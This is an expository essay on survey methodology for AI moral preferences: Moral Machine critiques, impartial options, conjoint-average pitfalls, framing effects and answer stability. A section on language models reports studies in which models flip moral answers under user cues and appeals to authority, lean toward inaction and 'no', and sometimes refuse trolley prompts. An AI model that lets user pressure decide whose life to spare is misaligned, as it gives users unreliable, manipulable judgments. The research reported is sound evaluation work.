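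More than 99% of users who saw the page moved at least one of its nine sliders, but this doesn't show how many moved any particular one. That number ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two-thirds of users left the least-moved slider where the website had put it. Awad and colleagues also plotted only the users who had moved each slider, which they regard as a stronger test. But users who wanted equal treatment and found the slider already in the middle had no reason to move it, so that plot excludes them.

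Anchoring makes the result for status more convincing, since users moved away from the positions that their own choices had produced, but it makes the result for age less convincing. Hundreds of thousands of people could have said that age should not count, and most did not. This is some evidence that the preference is real, but we don't know how many would have said so from a neutral start. The creators could have found out by giving each user random starting positions.

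### Saying what the car should do instead

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, find a different fault with the third option, which Bigman had helped to write. When a car must hit either a man or a woman, treating them "equally" doesn't specify which one it should hit.

They propose the term "impartiality" instead. Following the philosopher Bernard Gert, they call a choice impartial if a certain kind of consideration, such as gender, does not influence it. This only rules out some reasons for deciding, so an impartial car also needs a rule for what to do. It might stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between staying and swerving from one crash to the next. Choosing at random gives the man and the woman the same chance of survival. Staying on course also ignores gender, but it kills whoever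 is in the way, so their chances aren't equal.

The rules can have very different consequences. Suppose a car will kill both a mother and her child if it goes straight, only the child if it swerves left, and only the mother if it swerves right. Staying on course kills both, and choosing at random among the three options may do so too. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining two rules, so that the car first excludes the option that kills both and then chooses at random between the other two. A respondent who ticks "treat equally" could have any of these policies in mind.

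To test whether the rule affects people's answers, they asked 102 participants nine questions each in November 2023. The questions set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Each pair appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. In the alternating version, the third option spelled out both killings, as the other two did, which removed the advantage the Moral Machine's creators had complained about.

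Participants chose the impartial option 68.1% of the time overall. They chose it 76.1% of the time when the rule was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was to choose at random, and 61.1% when it was to alternate. The rate varied more between the pairs, from 89.5% for gender to 73.5% for status and 41.2% for age. In the remaining 58.8% of answers about age, participants saved the child.

Paulo and colleagues read all three options as expressions of impartiality, but people may have chosen them for other reasons. Someone might want the car to stay on course because swerving to kill seems worse than letting a crash happen, whoever the victims are. Counting that answer as impartial makes support for impartiality look too high. Support can also look too low, because someone who thinks age should not count may still choose to save the child if having a car take turns seems absurd.

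| Survey | Respondents | Impartial option | Ignore age | Ignore gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine dilemmas | Millions of self-selected visitors worldwide | None | Not measured | Not measured |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | 1,223 people in the US and UK, roughly representative | Treat the two groups' lives equally | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | 843 members of a US online panel | Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 61.1% | 92.6% |
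| Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman | 102 members of an online panel | Stay on course, choose at random, or alternate | 41.2% | 89.5% |

In the table, support for ignoring age falls as the option becomes more explicit about what the car will do. The wording may explain the fall, but the table can't prove it, because the sample also changed each time. The last survey had only 102 people, so sampling error alone could move its result by about ten points in either direction. That is too little to explain the gap of 20 points from the second study or 36 from the first.

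Comparisons within a single study are safer. Adding an option to treat people equally to the same questionnaire changed the answers greatly, and replacing one impartial rule with another changed the same people's answers by up to 15 points. But participants in the last survey saw all nine questions, with a notice asking them to pay attention to the differences, which may have encouraged them to answer the three versions differently.

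The contrast between age and gender holds across all three studies. Support for ignoring gender fell by only about eight points from the first study to the last and never dropped below 89%, so in these surveys most people reject choosing victims by gender whenever the wording allows them to say so. Support for ignoring age, however, fell from a large majority to a minority. This weakens one part of the argument in Paulo and Kirchmair's book. They cited the 61.1% as a sign that the public might favor ignoring age, but their own later survey found less than half in favor. Their appeal to the right to non-discrimination does not depend on either figure.

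All these respondents came from online panels, and those in Bigman and Gray's studies lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. Preferences about age differed a good deal between the Moral Machine's clusters. An option to ignore age might therefore be much more popular in Japan than in Brazil, but we can't tell from these surveys.

### What people resent after the crash

Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who give children no special status will face a strong backlash when driverless cars kill children. De Freitas and Cikara studied outrage directly in a 2021 paper. According to Paulo and colleagues, participants were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of a particular group, such as the old or the young, even if they didn't favor that group. They were less outraged by cars that chose at random.

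A rule that spares children could therefore provoke its own backlash once the public learned that the manufacturer had arranged for older people to die instead. The creators' forecast could still be right, because people might be angry about both a dead child and a car programmed to kill pensioners. The regulator would then have to compare the two reactions.

De Freitas and Cikara concluded that people prefer random choice to deliberate discrimination. A 2021 study by Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz also found a preference for randomizing, both in hypothetical cases and in decisions with real incentives. Paulo and colleagues think people like the impartiality of a random choice, not its randomness. Their result fits this, because staying on course, which is also impartial, was more popular than choosing at random. But staying on course also appeals to people because it requires no intervention,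 so the comparison doesn't isolate impartiality.

### When the average and the majority disagree

Even with better response options, a positive AMCE would not mean that a majority shares the preference. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) prove in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can be positive for a feature most people reject, even when every respondent is perfectly consistent.

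Imai (2020) reproduces their example in *Discussion*. Five voters choose between candidates who differ only in gender and party. There are four possible candidates and so six possible contests, and each voter picks the candidate they rank higher.

| Voters | Ranking, from best to worst | Contests in which each voter picks a man | Contests in which each voter picks a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Republican man, Republican woman, Democratic man, Democratic woman | 4 | 2 |
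| Two | Democratic woman, Republican woman, Democratic man, Republican man | 1 | 5 |

Three of the five voters always prefer the man when two candidates belong to the same party. Across all pairings, men receive 3 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 14 votes and women receive 3 × 2 + 2 × 5 = 16. The AMCE divides each total by 30, the number of times voters judge a candidate of that gender, because each gender has two candidates and each candidate faces three opponents before five voters. The AMCE for being a man is therefore 14/30 − 16/30 = −1/15, or about −0.07, which favors women even though the majority prefers men.

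This happens because the three voters choose by party first and use gender only to break ties, while the other two choose by gender first. The minority's gender preference therefore decides more contests and gets more weight in the average.

The same thing can happen with the car, even if every dilemma sets a man against a woman. Suppose three of five respondents go by the traffic light and spare the man when the light doesn't settle the matter, while the other two always spare the woman. If the light settles half of the dilemmas, and favors the man in half of those, the first three spare the man 75% of the time. Across all five respondents, the man is spared in 45% of choices and the woman in 55%, so the AMCE is 0.10 in favor of women. A developer who read that as a majority view would program the car to favor women, even though most respondents would spare the man when the light doesn't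 settle the matter.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the AMCE is used for. Imai observes that the two sides in political science agree about what the AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is the right quantity for studying elections. A regulator may have reason to give more weight to people who care more. But the AMCE measures intensity only as how often a feature outweighs the others the researcher happened to include, not as how wrong someone would think it to ignore that feature.

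Abramson and colleagues offer a method for calculating limits on the share of respondents who prefer a feature. In the Moral Machine, young always faced old, so simple arithmetic gives a minimum. A respondent who always spares the young contributes 1 to the average, which is the maximum. If each respondent counts equally, an AMCE of 0.49 therefore requires at least 49% of them to lean towards the young. The same calculation gives a minimum of 6% for staying on course.

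In their reply, Awad and colleagues argued that people who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing, and that the preference for sparing the young would have disappeared if millions had done so. But with about 2.3 million respondents, it would have disappeared only if nearly all of them had ignored age. If 51% ignored age and split their choices evenly between young and old, and the other 49% always spared the young, the AMCE would be 0.49, which is what the survey found.

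The Moral Machine result is thus compatible with a narrow majority ignoring age. It is not compatible with 77.3% ignoring age, the share that endorsed equal treatment in Bigman and Gray's first study, because the other 22.7% could not have raised the AMCE above 0.23. Either the website attracted people with different views, or many people who endorse equal treatment on a questionnaire still spare the child when they have to click on a picture. Bigman and Gray's experiment on gender makes the second explanation plausible, since nearly everyone endorsed equal treatment when it was an option, but most people saved women when it wasn't.

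The Moral Machine's data can't easily show which respondents ignored age, because each session contained only two dilemmas designed to test its effect. A researcher who wants to know how many people think age should count should ask each respondent directly, offer an option to ignore age, and state what the car will do if the respondent chooses that option.

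## Testing whether wording, order and viewpoint change the answers

The Moral Machine's creators suspected that people had chosen equal treatment partly because that option left out the word "kill". A researcher can check this by randomly assigning people to read a version with the word or a version without it. If the two groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the researcher has found a framing effect, which is a change in answers caused by wording, order or presentation when the facts described stay the same. The test works only if both versions describe the same facts and differ only in the element being tested.

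### Shifts and reversals

Some framing effects change the size of a majority, and others reverse it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found both kinds in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*. They asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy, about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In one story, somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it kills one person instead. In another, he pushes a hiker into its path, and in a third, he pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant read the side-track story and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each act from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

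When the side-track story came first, 24% of participants gave it the same rating as pushing the hiker, compared with 45% when it came second. Most people in both groups still saw a moral difference between the two acts. In the comparison with dropping someone, the share who rated the acts equally rose from 46% to 70%. This shift was only slightly larger (24 points rather than 21), but it reversed the majority because opinion was closer to an even split.

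A majority survives any shift smaller than its lead over 50%, so a 90% majority would survive a drop of 30 points, while a drop of ten would end a 55% majority. Researchers often deal with order effects by randomizing the order of the stories and averaging the answers. The average here would be about 58%, and a reader who saw only that figure would not know that the majority depended on which story people read first.

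Changing the order mostly affected ratings of the side-track story. Its average rating was 3.2 (slightly good) when people read it first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when they read it second. Pushing the hiker averaged 5.5 when read first and 5.2 when read second. People seem to have a firm view of pushing, but to adjust their rating of the side track to whatever they have just rated.

### Lives saved and lives lost

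The best-known framing effect comes from a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. A disease threatens to kill 600 people, and respondents choose between two programs. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of the people who read this version chose the certain program. A second group read that 400 people will die under the certain program, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

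Wording affects philosophers no less than other academics. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions of this problem, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were described in terms of survivors. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

Mandel argued in 2014 that respondents may be answering sensibly. They could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, so the two descriptions would state different facts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants then answered a second problem in the opposite wording, and the wording influenced them less than it had in the first. If a difference in meaning explained their answers, the wording should have influenced them just as much the second time. This counts against Mandel's reading but doesn't refute it, since some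 people may have wanted to look consistent.

Half of the participants also had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. They took much longer to answer, but the framing effect was no smaller. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get considered judgments from a survey by slowing people down. Still, a minute of thinking alone is a much weaker treatment than a citizens' jury whose members hear both descriptions and argue about them.

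The order of cases may affect which general principles people accept as well as how they judge the cases, but the evidence on principles conflicts. In a 2012 study by the same two researchers, philosophers judged several cases and then said whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of those who had seen side-effect cases first, 62% said it was worse, compared with 46% of those who had seen them last. The 2015 experiment did not reproduce this difference (59% and 62%), but only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original.

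Wording also matters in dilemmas closer to the car's. Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that people were more willing to divert a runaway trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments on such effects, with 49,564 participants. In experiments that gave each wording to a different group, the average difference was 0.50 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly, that is roughly 61% choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other. Small studies with weak effects seem to be missing from the journals, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. Either effect would reverse a close result but not an 80% majority.

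About 85% of the effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by type of scenario come from the disease problem or an adaptation of it, so we know much less about how much wording changes people's answers in other dilemmas, including those about cars.

### Causing harm and allowing it

People tend to judge causing harm more harshly than allowing the same harm, which psychologists call omission bias. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 21 samples and put the average difference at 0.45 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be small or large. They also found signs of publication bias, although the effect remained after most corrections for it.

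Calling it a bias to judge killing as worse than letting die prejudges a moral question. Many philosophers hold that view, and respondents who agree with them have not made a mistake. The difference in judgments becomes a framing effect when a researcher can describe the same conduct as either killing or letting die. For example, the researcher can choose to write that a car "stays on course" or that it "drives into three pedestrians".

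The Moral Machine's designers randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, so that a preference for inaction would not be mistaken for a preference between the groups. If sparing the child always required a swerve, the survey would understate how much people want to spare the child. The type of question also matters. Yeung and colleagues found a stronger preference for inaction in judgments of morality and blame than in decisions, so people asked whether the car acted wrongly may favor inaction more than people asked what it should do.

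### Where the respondent stands in the story

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), which Savulescu and colleagues cite, found that people approved of cars that save the most lives but were reluctant to buy one that would sacrifice its owner. The researchers ran six surveys of American online workers in 2015. Even participants who imagined riding in the car with a family member rated the sacrifice as moral on average.

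The fourth survey gives the cleanest comparison between approving of a program and buying a car that uses it, because the same 267 people answered every question on one scale. They divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The program that kills its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for use in the respondent's own car.

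The questions differ, so this gap is not a framing effect. Someone can consistently think a tax is fair and hope to avoid paying it. But the gap means that a manufacturer who asks customers what they would buy will get a different target from a regulator who asks citizens what is right. People can also morally approve of a choice without supporting a law that requires it. On average, participants opposed requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers, and their median likelihood of buying a car was 21 under such a regulation and 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these figures describe opinion at the very start of a public debate and may not last.

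A proper test of viewpoint keeps the question the same and changes only the respondent's place in the story. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, respondents judged a crash from the position of a pedestrian, a passenger or an observer. The pedestrian group was the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and the passenger group was the least willing. All groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. The pedestrian and observer groups agreed once five or more lives were at stake, but the gap between them and the passenger group never closed completely.

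A survey meant to inform a public rule should therefore not ask every respondent to imagine being in the car. *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* summarizes work by Martin and colleagues, who suggested that the conflict between approving of a car and being unwilling to buy it might disappear if people considered the positions of both passenger and pedestrian. A researcher could ask each respondent to judge the crash from both positions and report how many gave the same answer each time.

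### Do framing effects make moral judgments unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that if a person would call an act wrong under one description and right under an equivalent one, at least one of those judgments is mistaken. Since people's intuitions change in this way in many experiments, he concludes that no one should trust a moral intuition without independent support.

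Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that the reliability of moral intuitions depends on how often the frame decides the answer, which Sinnott-Armstrong never calculated. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling. Lying to a friend was judged worse than lying to a stranger by 88% of participants who read about the stranger first and 66% of those who read about the friend first. From this 22-point difference, she infers that 22% of people would have answered differently in the other order and 78% would not. Across 30 significant effects from several studies, she estimates that an average of 80% would not have changed their answer. The remaining 20% is well below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is too high for a belief to be justified.

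But subtraction gives only the minimum share of people whose answers could have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Given the figures of 88% and 66%, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could have answered differently. In one of the studies Demaree-Cotton includes, participants judged whether a man is obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53% thought so when the man was called Jim and 19% when he was "you". Among philosophers, the figures were 9% and 36%. An equal mix of the two groups would give 31% for Jim and 27.5% for "you". Subtraction would then imply that about 96% of judgments stayed the same, even though at least 30% would have changed.

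McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, raise the related objection that Demaree-Cotton's calculation conceals differences between people and between kinds of judgment. Demaree-Cotton accepts part of this. An average of 20% could mean that everyone is swayed one time in five, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. Researchers can tell these apart only by showing both versions to the same people, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong did for four types of framing in *Moral framing effects within subjects*.

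The studies she excluded matter more for AI. They asked people what they would choose, or how someone should act, without making clear that the question was a moral one. She excluded the disease problem and the trolley study by Petrinovich and O'Neill for this reason. That is fair in a debate about moral beliefs, but surveys for AI usually ask what the system should do. Applying her own method to Tversky and Kahneman's figures shows that only 50% of answers stay unchanged, and applying it to the philosophers' choices in 2015 gives 53%.

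Other features of the evidence favor her. She averaged only the significant effects, which makes framing look stronger than it is. Most of the cases are dilemmas that philosophers invented because the right answer is hard to see, and research outside ethics suggests that framing influences strongly held attitudes less. Hardly anyone would approve of torturing a child because of a change in word order, so Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion about moral intuitions in general goes too far. But real questions may contain several frames at once. If three independent frames each decided 20% of answers, only 51% of answers would be unaffected by framing. When she wrote, nobody had tested how frames combine.

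*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) points out in reply to her that even people who keep their verdict may come to hold it more or less firmly. A developer who trains a model on ratings would pass that change on to the model, while one who only counts verdicts would miss it.

A developer needs to know whether a result would hold under another fair presentation, but doesn't have to settle whether individual intuitions are justified. Whether the result would hold depends on the size of the majority as well as the effect of the presentation. In Bigman and Gray's second study, a 20-point drop would still leave a large majority who wanted cars to ignore gender, but would eliminate the majority who wanted them to ignore age.

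### Framing effects in language models

Suppose a model always picks the certain program in the disease problem, and a researcher scores it by its agreement with the philosophers. It agrees with 68% of them when the options are described in terms of survivors and 21% when they are described in terms of deaths, even though its choice is the same. A score from one wording is therefore hard to interpret even for a consistent model, and models are often inconsistent.

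Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. They then ran two further comparisons with about 480 people each. In moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question was.

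404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. Anyone who answers "no" to "Should the person leave the call to help?" ought to answer "yes" to "Should the person stay on the call rather than help?" When Cheung and colleagues reversed everyday questions in this way, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

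A model that answers "no" when asked whether to leave the call might be biased toward inaction or toward the word "no". To separate these biases, researchers have to vary independently which option requires action and which option "yes" refers to. Changing which option requires action can greatly change the results. According to 404 Media, the models picked the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time when it didn't, whereas people picked it about half the time in both cases. A benchmark where the altruistic option never required action would make these models look almost perfectly unselfish.

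The biases seem to come from training the models to be chatbots. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases, while the version without that tuning and one tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. The comparison covers only one model family, but it suggests that collecting people's ratings of a chatbot's replies won't remove a framing effect and may create one. A rater who sees one cautious "no" at a time can't tell that the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

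Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people could not be upheld.

#### Pushing in both directions

Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested whether a short cue changes which of two groups a model chooses to save. Each model answered first with no cue, then after a sentence such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group, and then after the same sentence about the other group. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups and the order of the options. They tested five model families, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, and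 adapted the method to two existing benchmarks. The cues shifted the models' choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while rerunning the same questions shifted them by 1 to 2.5.

In 44% of the life-saving conditions where a model had started out evenly split, it was easier to move towards one group than towards the other. Neither the original score nor a cue in only one direction could have shown this. Some cues also backfired. When DeepSeek had to choose between five young people and six old ones, it saved the young in five of eight trials after a cue in their favor, and in six of eight after a cue in favor of the old. Eight trials are too few to prove much, but 17.7% of all the significant effects in this task went against the cue.

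Some of these cues are arguably reasons to change the answer, not just different ways of framing the question. One is a statement that people in a recent survey preferred saving a particular group. If developers want a model to respect public preferences, perhaps it should take that into account. It is much harder to defend a model that changes its answer about who should live because the user says the choice would make her happy.

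Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, also pushed models in both directions, using appeals to experts or to the majority. On factual questions, the nine models followed pushes towards the right answer an average of 1.58 times as often as pushes away from it. On moral questions the ratio was 1.04, and Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. But before any pressure, the models had matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would produce. If their answers were unrelated to the benchmark's, pushes in either direction would amount to pressure to switch, and we would expect a ratio near 1. The models did often give way, dropping about 37% of the answers that matched the benchmark.

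#### One dilemma, several prompts

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini endorsed sacrificing one person to save five more often than GPT-4o did. They wondered whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian. Their prompt named the trolley problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the study with four models and three new prompts that each changed one thing. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" made little difference to most results. The table shows how often each model answered yes to the original prompt and the other two new ones, for both the trolley problem and a dilemma about pushing a person off a footbridge to save five.

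| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described in full | Trolley, "morally permissible?" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described in full | Footbridge, "morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

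GPT-4o's 14% support for pulling the lever is low mainly because 69% of its replies to that prompt were refusals or gave no clear answer. When the prompt described the scenario, GPT-4o said yes every time, and the difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared. In the footbridge case, some of the difference remained, since only the reasoning models ever recommended pushing when the prompt described the scenario.

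Himmelreich treats the prompts as different ways of eliciting the same disposition. But "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are slightly different questions, because an act can be permissible without being the one to recommend. GPT-4o-mini can therefore call pushing permissible and still advise against it without contradiction. More strangely, o3 recommended pushing in 43% of its answers when the prompt described the footbridge, but called pushing permissible in only 9% when the prompt merely named the dilemma. Those prompts differ in both description and question, so a further test would have to combine the full description with the question about permissibility. GPT-4o's result was 14%, down from 30% nine days earlier with the same prompt and model version, so answers can also change without any rewording.

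## Asking again: the same people later, and new samples elsewhere

Both people and GPT-4o can answer a question differently a week later, even when the wording is the same. Most surveys about the moral choices of AI systems ask each question only once, so they can't detect this.

A researcher can ask the same people again to check whether each of them holds a steady view, or ask new people to check whether the overall result holds. If a thousand people answer by tossing a coin, about half will say yes in every survey, so the result repeats although nobody has a view. If everyone in a village holds the same opinion for life and nobody in the next village shares it, a survey of the second village won't repeat the first one's result, even though the first village's views are steady.

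### The same patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. They invited each participant to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeated pairs.

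Three of the six pairs were easy and three were meant to be hard. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited only three years and had no dependents. The researchers then calculated each person's response stability for each pair:

Response stability = times the person chose their more frequent choice ÷ times they saw the pair

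Someone who picks the first patient in 16 of 20 showings has a stability of 0.80. The lowest possible value is 0.50.

In the larger of two studies, people gave their usual answer an average of 99% or more of the time on the easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on the hard ones. In the smaller study, only one pair really divided people, and they gave their usual answer to it 90% of the time. On these harder pairs, 10% to 14% of answers therefore differed from the person's usual one, although the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18%. Although most answers were stable, only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study answered all six pairs the same way every time.

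Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with more people, up to five sessions and eight features per patient. They set the difficulty of the repeated pairs by the number of trade-offs. In the easiest pairs, seven features favored one patient and one favored the other, while in the hardest, four favored each. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across pairs and was higher in those with more trade-offs.

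The formula overstates the stability of people who answer at random, because coin tosses rarely split evenly. Someone tossing a coin would average a stability of about 59% over 20 showings, and 66% over the six showings that three of Keswani and colleagues' sessions provided.

Most participants in both projects also did not finish. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 82 people for the larger study, of whom 52 gave at least half of the 600 answers and 29 gave all of them. In the later study, 1,410 people took part and 1,227 passed the attention checks, but only 404 completed three or more sessions and 132 completed all five. People who keep returning are probably more careful than those who quit, so the general public's answers may be less stable. However, some of the instability may come from boredom with judging 60 pairs of kidney patients in one sitting, which a short survey would avoid.

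As with the kidney questions, people often change their answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six of these dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, on a scale from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). Of all the ratings, 49% changed and 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, slightly below the 0.70 that psychologists conventionally treat as adequate for a test. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some researchers use a single dilemma to classify people as utilitarian or not, and that about one person in seven would be classified differently a week later.

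### What inconsistency does to a result

Suppose a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time and slips at random the other 10%. Her answers in two sessions differ when she slips in exactly one of them, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18% of the time. A model that always predicted her usual answer would be right about a single answer only 90% of the time, and no model could do better unless it could predict when she would slip.

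Suppose 70 people out of 100 prefer the first patient and everyone makes mistakes at this rate. Of the 70, 63 choose the first patient, and 3 of the other 30 do so by mistake. The survey result is then 66 to 34 instead of 70 to 30.

| Chance of a slip | Pairs of sessions that disagree | Best possible prediction of a single answer | What a true 70/30 split looks like | Chance that the majority of three answers is the usual one |
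|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 95% | 68/32 | 99% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 66/34 | 97% |
| 15% | 25.5% | 85% | 64/36 | 94% |
| 20% | 32% | 80% | 62/38 | 90% |

Published figures are hard to compare without this conversion. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of pairs of ratings fell on opposite sides of the midpoint, which corresponds to a slip rate of about 8%. In the hard kidney pair described above, people departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time, which implies that about a fifth of all pairs of answers disagreed, after allowing for differences between participants.

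A larger sample will not correct the 66 percent to 70, because the new respondents slip too. The correction requires the slip rate, which a researcher can measure only by asking the same people more than once. With a slip rate of 10 percent, the corrected share is (0.66 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.70.

In that hard pair, 52.9% of all answers favored the first patient. Boerstler and colleagues write that the instability makes it hard to be certain of this choice. But if slips were equally likely on both sides, correcting for them would raise the majority to about 54%. The small sample is a more serious problem, because the margin of error with 52 people is about 14 points.

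Ghafouri and colleagues found that slips in people's ratings of chatbots favored one answer over the other. Such slips can reverse a majority. Suppose 55% of people prefer the first patient but give that answer only 80% of the time, while the other 45% prefer the second patient and say so 97% of the time. The first patient then gets only about 45% of the answers. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people again and comparing how often each group changes its answer.

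Asking three times and taking the majority answer helps a lot when slips are rare, but much less when a person gives her usual answer only 60% of the time, because the majority then matches it only 65% of the time. Most of the instability comes from such close decisions. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature, then used these weights to calculate a priority score for every patient. On the hard pairs, people's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were closer (the gap between scores had a correlation of 0.43 with stability).

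A developer can't simply drop the close calls, because they best show how a person weighs, say, years of life gained against years spent waiting. Nearly everyone agrees on the easy pairs, so those reveal little about how people make such trade-offs.

A person whose answers vary on a close call may be indifferent between the patients, and as Boerstler and colleagues note, her underlying view could then be steady. The choice still matters to the patients, though, and a hospital system that treated her latest answer as a firm preference would be allocating the kidney by something like a coin toss, even though no one had chosen that policy.

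### Models trained on changing answers

Response stability uses only the pairs that come back. To use the rest of the answers, Keswani and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and compared the verdicts:

Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

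If two models agree on 85% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. A value of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance.

Two such models will differ somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, because each is trained on only 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who always apply the same rule. In the larger study's simulation, models trained on different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of pairs, before any adjustment for chance. For real participants, models of the same person agreed on 80% and models of two different people agreed on 73%, so by this measure participants resembled their past selves only slightly more than they resembled other participants.

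The gap between 89% and 80% doesn't establish that people changed how they decided, although Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence of that. Their simulated people never slip, and a person with a fixed rule and occasional random slips would also produce models that agree less than 89% of the time. Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change, because agreement between a person's models fell as the time between sessions grew, which random slips would not cause. But the correlation was only −0.12, so any drift over these few days was small for most people.

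The less stable participants were also harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 people in the more stable half on both and 153 in the less stable half on both. When they trained a separate small neural network on each person's answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. When they trained the language model GPT-2 on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was only 5 points, but GPT-2 made more errors than the personal networks for every group.

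Some of the gap arises because people's slips limit how well any model can predict their single answers. If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time, a model that is right about her usual answer in 90% of cases will match only 82% of her single answers, since 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Comparisons between models of stable and unstable people should therefore score the models against each person's usual answer, or at least report the highest accuracy that slips allow.

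Random slips make a model of someone's answers inaccurate from the start, while a real change of view makes it less accurate over time. For the people who were less stable on both measures, Keswani and colleagues' personal models got worse with the number of questions since training, in three of the four sessions they trained on. Those people probably both made slips and changed their views.

### Reflection or noise

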